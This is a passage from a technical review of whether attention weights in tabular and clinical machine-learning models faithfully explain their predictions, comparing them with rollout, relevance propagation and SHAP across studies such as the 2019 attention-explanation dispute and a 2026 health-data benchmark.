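where eₖ is the code's learned vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and xⱼₖ is 1 if the code is in the record. Suppose a diagnosis has the vector (2, −1), its visit has α = 0.5 and β = (0.3, 0.8), and W is (1, 2). Rescaling gives (0.6, −0.8), the output layer turns this into 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, and multiplying by α gives −0.5. The diagnosis lowers the score by 0.5, although its visit has half of all the visit weight. Choi and colleagues warn that α alone shows which visit was influential but not why.

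These contributions have signs and, with a constant, add up to the score before its conversion to a probability, as an EBM's terms do. But an EBM has a fixed entry for each value of a feature, while α and β depend on the patient's history. Choi and colleagues hold both fixed when they interpret the model, so the −0.5 is what the diagnosis added given those weights. Deleting the diagnosis from the record could change the score by a different amount, because the weights of all the visits could change too.

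### Attention across features and across rows

The tabular foundation model TabPFN v2, the subject of *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), has both feature attention and row attention. Feature attention can suggest which columns mattered, and row attention which past cases did.

In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) adapted TabPFN v2 to medical tables with tens of thousands of features and derived a relevance score from feature attention. Each row has an extra cell for the outcome label. They take the label cell's attention weights on the features and average them over rows, heads and layers; they do not use row attention. López-García and colleagues do the same with their model but average only over the rows being predicted, so the labelled rows do not influence the average directly.

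Attention weights can give a relevance score for each column only if each vector in the network corresponds to one column. By default, TabPFN v2 combines features into groups, adds new features and may drop some, so Kolberg and colleagues had to switch these steps off. The newer TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to 20,000 columns, but López-García and colleagues report that each member of its ensemble processes only some of them. The weights from one member therefore cannot cover every column of a table that wide.

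Other foundation models have no feature attention to read when they compare rows. TabDPT, for example, represents each row as a single vector. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, found that this design choice also affects predictions. When they added seven irrelevant features per original feature to 42 public datasets, the median loss in R², the share of variance explained, was 0.071 for TabDPT and 0.001 for TabPFN v2. The two models also differ in their training data, so Zhao and colleagues trained small versions of both designs on identical tasks. The version with feature attention was much more accurate when only a few features mattered, but the gap nearly vanished when all features mattered. This suggests that feature attention helps a network select features, but not that averaging its weights shows which features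 the network selected.

Row attention supports another kind of explanation, in which the prediction is a weighted vote among training rows. Suppose a model puts a weight of 0.6 on a past applicant who defaulted, 0.3 on one who repaid and 0.1 on another who defaulted. The vote gives a default risk of 0.7. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that TabPFN v2 behaves much like this. In one late layer, the weights concentrate on a handful of training rows, and a vote with those weights had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities over 49 datasets. The correlation was highest for yes-or-no outcomes, at 0.93. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers made the weights equal.

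A doctor could use such weights to look up the past patients behind a prediction. But the weights do not show which features made those patients similar. The network learns its own measure of similarity, so two applicants with similar data may not be similar by that measure. The list of cases therefore does not provide the principal reasons that a refused applicant must receive.

The same vote fails on TabICLv2, which compresses each row into one vector before comparing rows. With its row weights, the vote was right in 47% of cases, while the model itself was right in 86%. Biloš and colleagues could reproduce the model's predictions by averaging the vectors of each class and choosing the class with the nearest average. None of TabICLv2's layers concentrated weight on a few rows, so the weights can't be used to produce a short list of similar cases. Two foundation models with nearly the same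 accuracy can therefore need different explanations.

### Following attention through the layers

All the averages above treat late-layer weights as weights on the original features, although the vectors in those layers already mix information from different features. To trace the weights back to the input, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*.

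Rollout first accounts for the residual connection, which adds each vector's old state to its update. It replaces each layer's weight matrix W with

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, so half of each vector comes from its own previous state. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. This is the same as multiplying the weights along every path from an input to the output and adding up the paths.

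For example, take a network with two layers, a summary token and two features:

| Vector being updated | Layer 1: weight on age, income | Layer 2: weight on age, income |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Age | 1.0, 0 | not needed |
| Income | 0.9, 0.1 | not needed |

The FT-Transformer's average for the summary token is 0.35 for age and 0.65 for income. But after layer 1, much of the income vector comes from age. Rollout counts three paths from age to the summary token: one through the summary token's own earlier state (0.5 × 0.25), one through the income vector (0.4 × 0.45) and one through the age vector (0.1 × 1). They add up to about 0.41, which puts age ahead of income, at about 0.35. The remaining 0.25 comes from the summary token's own starting state.

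Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout as a post-hoc method and warn that it makes many simplifying assumptions. One is that the old state and the update contribute equally, although in a real network either can be much larger. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of methods for image models, adds that rollout treats the flow of information as linear, ignoring the non-linear layers between the attention layers. Rollout also ignores the values, so it would still rank age first in the table at the start of this section, and it cannot distinguish evidence for default from evidence against it.

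Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, follow only the path with the largest product of attention weights. They sort the features into groups, such as "distances" or "soil types" in a forestry dataset, and report the group where that path begins. Their method needs a network with one attention head per layer, so they train a simpler network to imitate the original and explain the simpler one. As with LIME, the imitation may disagree with the original. They say they aim for plausible explanations, which are not necessarily faithful.

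### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the vectors of the last layer. It then divides each vector's share among the vectors of the layer before, and continues back to the features. The method applies SHAP's efficiency axiom to every layer, so the shares in each layer, and the features' final shares, should add up to the output score.

A simple version multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it. Ali and colleagues prove that, in a transformer, this breaks the rule in attention, because the attention weights also change with the inputs, and in layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Doubling the vector before normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged, so the slopes nearly cancel and almost all the relevance disappears.

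Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants while computing the explanation. Each input to an attention step then gets relevance in proportion to its weight times its value. In the first example of this section, the contributions were 0.07, −0.40 and 0.10. Suppose the later layers multiply the output of −0.23 by −2, so that the final score is 0.46. The relevances are then −0.14 for age, 0.80 for creatinine and −0.20 for earlier admissions. Creatinine lowered the output of the attention step but raised the final score, which neither the attention weights nor rollout could show.

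Treating the weights as constants means that no relevance passes through the query, a drawback Ali and colleagues acknowledge. The diabetes flag that only directs attention would therefore get a relevance of zero. RETAIN's formula has the same drawback because it also holds the weights fixed.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, combines the two approaches. It computes relevance for each attention head, weights it by gradients for a particular class, removes negative contributions and combines the rest across layers. The scores for "default" and "repay" can therefore differ, whereas rollout gives the same scores for both.

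In *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2023) applied the rules of Ali and colleagues to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. In their tests, this method, LRPTrans, did clearly better than raw attention on doctors' and nurses' notes but only slightly better on hourly measurements. They suggest the difference was smaller for the measurements because that network had fewer layers, so raw attention missed less.

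### The NatWest study

A study led by the University of Edinburgh shows why it is worth checking what an "explainable attention" model uses as its explanation. In *Explainable Self-Attention Modeling for Financial Vulnerability Prediction* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on anonymised customer records from NatWest, a British bank. The table has 24 features and 1,437,900 rows, each covering one person for one week between August 2019 and March 2024. Attention mixes the features within a row, and the model treats every week separately. The model predicts whether the person received social benefits that week, which the researchers use as a proxy for financial vulnerability.

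Xu and colleagues use LRPTrans to produce explanations, rather than using the attention weights themselves. Their diagram shows relevance starting at the score for the chosen class and moving back through the layers to the features, with the attention weights held constant. A customer's explanation is therefore post-hoc, as with SHAP, and the same procedure would work on a transformer that was not described as explainable.

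Xu and colleagues averaged the relevance scores separately for correct and incorrect predictions of each class. When the model correctly predicted benefit receipt, variable income, irregular payments, unemployment and source of income had the highest average scores, while age, sex and postal district had low averages. When it correctly predicted no benefits, all the averages were small. They conclude from this that the model detects signs of risk and does not weigh them against signs of safety.

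The small averages are weak evidence for that conclusion, because relevance scores can be positive or negative. If income strongly lowered the score for some customers and raised it for others, the average could be close to zero even though income mattered for every customer. Averaging the absolute values would have avoided this.

The choice of outcome also complicates the explanations. The paper uses benefits as the outcome but also lists them among the income features, and it does not explain how the researchers kept the two apart. The model ranked people well overall, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rarer positive cases, was only 0.47, so the inputs probably did not include the outcome itself. But "source of income" may still partly reveal whether someone receives benefits.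 A high relevance score for that feature could therefore reflect the model accurately without helping a bank much in identifying who is financially vulnerable.

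## Testing attention weights by changing the model or its inputs

A relevance score calculated from attention is a hypothesis about what the network uses. To test it, researchers change the attention weights, other parts of the network or the features, and check whether the predictions change as the score implies. The best-known tests come from a 2019 dispute over networks that process text.

### The 2019 dispute

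In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly tested bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. An attention layer averages these vectors, and the network computes its prediction from the average.

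Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when one word is deleted. On the text classification tasks, the average rank correlation with the gradients (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. A correlation of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network that computes each word's vector without looking at the other words, the correlations were higher, from 0.65 to 0.81. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention weights in LSTMs are hard to interpret because each vector may contain information from the whole text.

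They then kept the vectors fixed and changed the weights. For one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, which changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found a set of weights that favoured the word "was". Every dataset contained many texts with such alternatives.

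One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the network had detected diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are such strong evidence that the network has to attend to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. In a trained network, the weights come from layers that learned together with the rest of the model. The search bypassed those layers and chose new weights for each text. The average film review in one dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep a single number almost constant. The search did not show that any trained network would produce such weights, a limit that Jain and Wallace also acknowledge.

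Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. Suppose a hospital model takes a weighted average of three values, 0.8 for creatinine, 0.8 for urea and 0 for age. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an output of 0.72, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The first set is still the one the network calculated, but it does not show that the prediction needed creatinine, because urea could have had the larger weight with the same result.

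### Tests with trained networks

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that compare whole trained networks. The simplest test trains a network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They excluded these datasets from further tests because weights that aren't needed for good performance cannot explain much. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights were useful there.

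Another test gives the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the LSTM's weights identify informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores with weights from different sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Sentiment of sentences | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
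| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Learned by an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned on its own. This is evidence that the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but it does not show that the LSTM's own predictions depended on those words.

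The adversary in the last row is a second LSTM, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to reproduce the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. It succeeded on all four tasks. On the diabetes task, its F1 score was also 0.775, although its attention weights differed from the original ones by 0.41 on average, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Some of that difference is ordinary variation, because networks trained from different random seeds also differ in their attention weights. The adversary's weights were usually poor guides for the simple network, but not on the anaemia task.

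This test has limits too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train such adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different weights on those tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that a large distance between two sets of weights is hard to interpret without knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset. The adversary's weights may reflect a second legitimate reason for the same prediction.

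Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their adversarial models should concern anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. On these tasks, the learned attention weights carried information about which words were useful, but a network with very different attention weights could make almost the same predictions.

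### Clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the original experiments on notes from intensive care and from 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery. The networks predicted outcomes such as readmission within 30 days and death within a year.

Attention raised the LSTM's area under the ROC curve from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year. Logistic regression on the words in the notes scored 0.70 and 0.82, which the LSTM matched only with attention. Yet the attention weights had average correlations of only 0.24 to 0.49 with the gradients, and for most patients the researchers could change the weights without changing the prediction.

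They also replaced the LSTM's weights with weights calculated from the logistic regression's coefficients, without retraining the network. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.83 to 0.80 for death, and it rose slightly for complications of knee surgery. A doctor could therefore see different words highlighted while the model ranked patients by risk about as well as before.

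However, replacing the learned weights lowered the area under the precision-recall curve for death within a year from 0.47 to 0.41. This measure is more sensitive to errors on rare outcomes. The learned weights therefore improved the model's predictions, but a gain in accuracy from attention is not evidence that a reader can interpret the weights as reasons.

### Attention scores on tables

There are fewer ways to rearrange attention weights over a table's 20 features than over the thousands of words in a hospital note. But 20 weights can still change in many ways without changing the model's output, and transformers for tables mix information between features much as an LSTM mixes it between words. The warnings from 2019 therefore apply to tables, although the numerical results do not.

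Gorishniy and colleagues tested the FT-Transformer's averaged attention against permutation importance on eight datasets. On California Housing, which has eight features, the average rank correlation with permutation importance over five runs was 0.81 for attention and 0.84 for integrated gradients. The standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.08, so the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

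A correlation of 0.81 still allows noticeable errors. By Spearman's formula, a ranking of eight features has this correlation with the correct ranking if the first and third features are swapped and the sixth and eighth are swapped. Gorishniy and colleagues call averaged attention a heuristic, and they compared only global rankings, calculated on the training rows. Attention could pass this test and still give the most weight to the wrong features for an individual applicant, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

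López-García and colleagues cite the 2019 dispute as their reason for testing the attention scores of their foundation model, TabOmics. They generated tables with 200 to 30,000 features, of which only three, five or seven carried information about the outcome. Each table had 50 labelled rows and 200 rows to predict. They measured how often an informative feature had a higher attention score than a noise feature.

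TabOmics averaged between 83% and 86% at every width, while a random forest's built-in importance scores fell from 73% on the narrowest tables to 53%, close to chance, as the tables grew wider. But with 30,000 features, a success rate of 86% means that more than 4,000 noise features still rank above an informative one on average. Some informative features may be near the top and others far down, so a short list of the highest scores could miss several of them.

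In the same experiment, on tables with 30,000 features, the attention scores of the older TabPFN-Wide model recovered the planted informative features about as well as TabOmics's scores did. But TabPFN-Wide's predictions were no better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.484. Its attention scores identified predictive features without the model predicting the outcome well, so high recovery of planted features is not enough to establish faithfulness.

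For cancer data, where nobody knows the correct ranking, López-García and colleagues ranked genes by attention and trained a logistic regression on the highest-ranked ones. Across eight tumour classification tasks, the top 50 genes gave an average area under the ROC curve of 0.955, compared with 0.953 for all the genes and 0.884 for 50 random genes. This is good evidence that attention can be used to select useful genes. It is weaker evidence about what TabOmics itself relies on, because the logistic regression made the predictions.

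The ranking also varied with the training data. Lists of the top 100 genes from two different subsets of patients had about 51 genes in common. A simple statistical test of each gene on its own gave lists with about 76 in common, while the random forest's lists shared about 25.

In the two breast cancer tasks, the ten highest-ranked genes included an average of 4.8 and 4.2 genes from PAM50, a standard set used to define subtypes of the disease, compared with fewer than 0.1 expected by chance. The labels in these datasets were PAM50 subtypes, so the model was ranking highly some of the genes used to define the outcome it predicted. López-García and colleagues say that the overlap is not independent biological validation.

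### Removing attention heads

Averaging attention over all heads gives each head equal weight in the feature ranking. In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) tested how much individual heads matter in TransTab, a transformer for tables with six layers of eight heads. They trained it on 40 public datasets.

They scored each head by multiplying its output by the gradient of the training error with respect to that output, adding up the products and taking the absolute value. A head scores high if a small change in the strength of its output would noticeably change the error. They then removed 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the 48 heads in different orders and measured how well the model still predicted.

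Removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved performance best in 116 of the 160 comparisons (72.5%). A random order was best in 33, and removing the highest-scoring heads first was best in 11. So the scores usually identified heads the model could do without. On one dataset with 736 rows, the ordinary version of the model began to lose performance only after 15 heads were removed.

The positions of the important heads varied by dataset, with no consistent pattern across layers. In a dataset of software measurements, layer 3 contained mostly unimportant heads but also the single most important head in the network. Averaging all heads equally could hide that head's weights among those of heads that barely affect the prediction. One could instead weight each head by its importance, but JadAllah and colleagues did not test whether this ranks features better. They scored heads rather than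 features and studied only one architecture.

### Making attention uniform in TabPFNv2

Biloš and colleagues made a more drastic change to TabPFNv2, the foundation model whose predictions resemble a weighted vote among training rows. In layer 9, they replaced the attention weights across rows with equal weights for every labelled row. Average accuracy over 49 datasets fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what a model would get by always predicting the most common class.

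Unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter, they did not retrain the network with equal attention weights. Their experiment therefore shows that this trained model needs unequal attention across rows, but not that a model trained with equal attention would perform as badly. Part of the drop in performance may come from giving the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

These weights belong to rows and do not show which features made two patients similar, so the result does not validate attention as a ranking of features. Biloš and colleagues found that distance in the original features explained only about 17% of the variation in the layer-9 weights on a typical dataset, while distance between the vectors from the previous layer explained about 49%. A doctor comparing the two patients' records would therefore often not see why the model had matched them.

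The same experiment on feature attention would show that the model depends on unequal weights, but not that the feature with the largest weight has the largest effect. A network can depend on its attention weights even when they have no simple interpretation. In TabICLv2, equal weights in all 12 of the later layers cut accuracy by 29 percentage points, even though a vote using the original row weights had failed to reproduce the model's predictions.

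### Tests before showing attention scores

A hospital or lender can adapt these experiments to its own model. A sensible first test is to train a second copy of the network with all feature-attention weights equal and compare the two on rows held out from training. If the second copy predicts equally well, the learned weights are a poor basis for an explanation. If it does worse, the learned weights help the model predict, but the developers still have to check whether they rank the features correctly. With a foundation model that they cannot retrain, developers can make the weights equal at prediction time, but a fall in accuracy is then harder to interpret.

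Developers can add noise features to test whether the attention scores separate signal from noise. They copy several real columns, shuffle the values within each copy, and train the model with the extra columns. The shuffled copies have realistic values but no relationship to the outcome. If some of them regularly score higher than real features, the institution should not present those real features as reasons based on attention alone. Developers can also generate an artificial outcome from a known formula and check whether the scores identify the features in it. They need to check prediction accuracy too, because TabPFN-Wide identified informative features while predicting no better than chance.

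To test the global feature ranking given by the averaged attention scores, the developers compare it with a ranking by permutation importance, calculated on the held-out rows. Shuffling a column can create impossible rows, so unexpected results for strongly correlated features need a closer look. If the two rankings agree, this supports a statement such as "income is the model's most important feature overall", but not the reasons in an individual applicant's letter.

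To test whether the attention scores identify the reasons for individual predictions, the developers take several hundred held-out people, replace each person's highest-scoring feature with values from other people, and record the average change in predicted risk. They repeat this with a randomly chosen feature and with the lowest-scoring one. If the changes are 9 percentage points for the top feature, 3 for a random one and 1 for the lowest, the scores have identified features that affect the prediction. If all three changes are about 4 points, the ranking does not show which features affect the prediction more. If replacing a low-scoring feature causes a large change, that feature may only direct attention to other features, as the diabetes flag does. Related features also need to be tested together, because removing a bankruptcy may change nothing while a court judgment remains in the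 record.

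## Attention and SHAP compared on the same data

Testing attention by changing the model or its inputs takes some work. Many researchers instead compare an attention ranking of the features with a SHAP ranking and treat agreement as support for both. How much support agreement gives depends on how they obtained the rankings.

### Requirements of a fair comparison

The attention and SHAP rankings have to come from the same trained model, but in published comparisons they often don't. When Arık and Pfister introduced TabNet, they reported that its masks gave the key feature of a mushroom dataset 43% of the importance, while LIME, integrated gradients and a third method gave it less than 30%. They took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper. *InterpreTabNet* (2024), which modifies TabNet to produce sparser masks, compares those masks with SHAP values for the boosted-tree packages XGBoost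 and LightGBM.

Different models can rely on different features. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) applied SHAP to two fraud detectors, an LSTM and XGBoost. The two feature rankings were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.145 (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.13). If the LSTM's attention weights disagreed with XGBoost's SHAP values, the difference between the models could be enough to explain it.

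SHAP rankings also depend on the software used. In the same study, two SHAP programs applied to the same LSTM produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.49, so a similar correlation between attention and SHAP would not be evidence against attention.

The next requirement is to remove the signs from the SHAP values, because attention weights are never negative. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) does this by taking absolute values. This has to happen before averaging across patients. If a blood test has a SHAP value of +0.10 for one patient and −0.10 for another, the average is zero, but the average absolute value is 0.10.

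The two methods must also group the features in the same way. An FT-Transformer has one vector, and so one attention score, for home ownership. Other models split it into yes-or-no columns for owning, renting and having a mortgage, each with its own SHAP value. Suppose these values are +0.06, −0.02 and +0.01 for one applicant. Their sum is 0.05, but the sum of their absolute values is 0.09, which could move home ownership up several places in the SHAP ranking. The cleanest solution is to treat the three columns as a single player when computing SHAP. Taking the absolute value of the sum of the three signed values is a reasonable approximation.

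Researchers also have to decide how far down the rankings to compare. On a table of loans, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them quite differently, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43. The column for owning a home ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. A low correlation over all the features is less worrying if the rankings differ only in the lower positions. Two rankings of 50 features with an identical top five and a random order below that have an expected Spearman correlation of only about 0.27. A comparison should therefore report both the overlap among the top features and the correlation over the full list.

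Even a comparison that meets all these conditions measures only how well the attention and SHAP rankings agree. When they disagree about a feature, someone still has to change that feature and see whether the prediction changes.

### Liver cancer

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable deep learning model*, computed both rankings from a single TabNet. Their patients had liver cancer and were taking atezolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours but can also make it attack healthy organs. The model uses 51 measurements from before the first dose to predict whether such a side effect will need treatment or other active management within three months. The researchers trained it on 453 patients at one hospital and tested it on 201 patients at two others, where its area under the ROC curve was 0.78.

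| Rank | TabNet's masks | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CD4/CD8 ratio (two types of immune cell) | CD4/CD8 ratio |
| 2 | Immunoglobulin G (an antibody) | Immunoglobulin G |
| 3 | Albumin | Albumin |
| 4 | Platelet count | Age |
| 5 | CD19-positive B cells | Platelet count |
| 6 | Neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio | CD19-positive B cells |
| 7 | Age | Cancer stage |
| 8 | Cancer stage | |

SHAP and the attention masks rank the same three features highest, in the same order. Two random rankings of 51 features would match in this way about once in 125,000 tries. Below the top three, the main difference is age, which is fourth under SHAP and seventh in the masks. The Spearman correlation over the seven features in both lists is 0.89, but this overstates the agreement because it leaves out the other 44 predictors.

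The sixth feature in the mask ranking, the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, is not among the 51 predictors that Pan and colleagues list, although the two cell counts that form it are. Either the model had an input missing from the list, or the mask ranking contains an error.

The SHAP values also have a direction, which the masks lack. Higher immunoglobulin G and older age generally raised the predicted risk, while higher albumin and platelet counts lowered it.

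Pan and colleagues also retrained TabNet on only the ten features with the highest SHAP importance. The area under the curve in the test hospitals fell from 0.78 to 0.75, so those ten features contain most of the usable signal. But they did not test it with the top ten features from the masks, or with ten random features, so we can't tell from this experiment which ranking is better.

### TabPFN on synthetic tables

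In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, James Hu and Mahdi Ghelichi of TD Bank compared attention and SHAP in TabPFN on tables where they knew which features determined the label. The first table had 1,500 training rows, two features that determined the label and six random ones. TabPFN predicted well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.974.

The two informative features received most of the attention in the last layer and had by far the largest SHAP values. The SHAP values of the six random features were negligible. Both methods ranked the same informative feature first. This is good evidence that neither method is badly wrong on an easy problem, although a random ranking of the eight features would have a 1 in 28 chance of putting the two informative ones on top.

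A harder version had 512 features, including copies of the informative ones that Hu and Ghelichi had altered with non-linear formulas. With eight such copies, one original feature stayed at the top of the SHAP ranking, but the other dropped out of the top two. Hu and Ghelichi call this consistent with their attention measurements, in which informative features also sometimes lost their places. Those measurements only show how high the original features ranked, so a feature could have lost its place under both methods but to a different copy in each.

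The predictions remained accurate throughout, so the model may have used the copies. In that case, both explanations were faithful to the model but would mislead a reader who wanted to know which features had generated the outcome.

### Cases of disagreement

Other comparisons have found much less agreement. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) trained transformers of several depths on tabular data and compared attention rollout with GradientExplainer, a version of SHAP for neural networks. In one representative network, the two methods shared several of their six most important variables. However, the correlation between their complete rankings was close to zero at every depth. Random ordering among unimportant variables could explain some of this, but the calculation above suggests that strong agreement on the most important variables would usually keep the correlation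 clearly above zero.

*Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026) describes a network that predicts the number of pedestrians in a street from the surrounding buildings. Its attention weights and SHAP values also gave different results, and the researchers could not identify the cause. They suggest that attention measures how much the network refers to each zone around the street, while SHAP measures how much a feature contributes to the prediction. They choose SHAP as the more reliable method because it rests on Shapley's axioms.

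The first suggestion is plausible, but the axioms are a weak reason for the choice. They govern how SHAP divides a prediction among the features. Marques-Silva and colleagues built models in which the only feature that could change the output received a SHAP value of zero, even when the values were computed exactly. A direct test, such as altering the buildings in one zone and rerunning the network, would have been better evidence.

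### sTabNet's claim to beat SHAP

Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues make the boldest claim for attention in *Escaping the forest* (2026). They designed sTabNet, a neural network with few connections and an attention layer that rescales each feature before the rest of the network uses it. They conclude that sTabNet's attention weights separate informative features from noise better than SHAP values do.

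The comparison of sTabNet's attention weights with SHAP used synthetic tables with 1,000 rows and 100 features, ten informative and 90 noise. The task was to sort the rows into six classes, and a setting controlled how far apart the classes were. The measure was the gap, in each table, between the average importance of the informative features and that of the noise features. This gap was wider for the attention weights than for SHAP, especially when the classes were hard to separate.

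But the SHAP values came from XGBoost and the attention weights from sTabNet. On the hardest tables, XGBoost performed little better than chance. If a model has not learned the signal, a faithful explanation of that model should not highlight it. Raieli and colleagues come close to this point when they write that the SHAP explanations depend on XGBoost's accuracy. The experiment is therefore evidence that sTabNet found the informative features more reliably than XGBoost did. To compare the explanation methods, they would have had to run SHAP on sTabNet.

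They also removed features one at a time, starting with those that had the highest attention weights, and retrained the network after each removal. Accuracy fell sharply, which supports using the weights to select features. The drop is weaker evidence about what the original network relied on, because each result comes from a new network.

The size of an sTabNet weight is also partly arbitrary. The layer multiplies each feature by a learned factor and a softmax weight, and the next layer multiplies the result by its own weights. If a developer halved the factor for one feature and doubled that feature's weights in the next layer, every prediction would stay the same, but the feature's attention score would be half as large. Its SHAP values would not change, because they depend only on the predictions. The synthetic results suggest that training may produce factors of sensible sizes, but the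 design does not guarantee it.

The study's preprint, *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (2024), also ranks the 14 features of a census table used to predict income. Attention and SHAP both put capital gains first and age third. The Spearman correlation between the two full rankings is 0.58. Capital losses rank fourth by attention but eleventh by SHAP, and sex ranks eleventh by attention but sixth by SHAP. Someone checking the model for discrimination could reach different conclusions depending on which ranking they used. The preprint does not specify which model the SHAP values explain, so the rankings may again differ because they come from different models.

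### The benchmark on four health datasets

The July 2026 *PLOS ONE* study by Qureshi and colleagues is the broadest of these comparisons. It covers SHAP, LIME, EBMs, TabNet and Anchors, a post-hoc method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule. It uses four datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, on caesarean births, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early signs of diabetes.

The researchers first trained five models with mostly default settings. They used the random forest for all the post-hoc explanations (SHAP, LIME and Anchors) because it had the best average rank on the F1 score. The EBM and TabNet explanations are intrinsic, so they describe those models rather than the forest.

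They then used six measures:

- Fidelity: how closely LIME or SHAP reproduces the forest's probability, and how often it gives the same yes-or-no answer.
- Simplicity: the number of features whose attribution exceeds a set fraction of the largest one. For Anchors, it is the number of conditions in the rule.
- Consistency: the rank correlation between two methods' top features, averaged over the top two, three, four and five.
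- Robustness: the total change in the attributions after adding a little noise to the row. For Anchors, it is the share of features that differ between the two rules.
- Precision: how often the forest makes the same prediction for other rows that fit an Anchors rule.
- Coverage: the share of rows that fit the rule.

SHAP's fidelity for the probability was 1.000 on every dataset, while LIME's ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. TreeSHAP's construction guarantees a score of 1.000, so the difference does not show that SHAP is better than LIME, as Qureshi and colleagues also note.

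#### Rankings that seem to run in opposite directions

The consistency results look like strong evidence that attention and SHAP conflict:

| Dataset | Rows | Forest's accuracy | TabNet's accuracy | TabNet and SHAP | LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean births | 26,284 | 98.5% | 95.1% | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1,151 | 67.9% | 54.3% | −0.47 | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 97.1% | 43.3% | −0.50 | 0.16 |
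| Early diabetes | 520 | 99.4% | 39.7% | −0.57 | 0.66 |

TabNet's masks correlated negatively with SHAP on all four datasets. But the SHAP values were computed for a different model, a forest, and TabNet barely worked on three of the datasets. The less accurate TabNet was, the more its ranking differed from the forest's SHAP ranking. Four datasets are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in size, but the pattern is what one would expect if the disagreement came from TabNet's failure to learn the task. Qureshi and colleagues warn readers not to interpret these correlations as disagreement about a single model.

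The negative values may also overstate the disagreement. The correlation compares two short lists, and the published formula does not cover features that appear on only one of them. If the software treats such a feature as tied for last place on the other list, two top-five lists with nothing in common have a correlation of about −0.86. Unrelated rankings would then tend to score below zero, even though neither reverses the other. LIME and SHAP, which did explain the same forest, had a correlation of only 0.08 on the eye-disease data, so explaining the same model does not ensure agreement.

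#### Size and stability

In the next table, the first number in each cell is the average number of features whose attribution is above 10% of the largest. The second is the average change in the explanation after noise is added.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | EBM | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean births | 1.8 / 0.048 | 3.9 / 0.000 | 7.7 / 0.000 | 4.3 / 0.001 |
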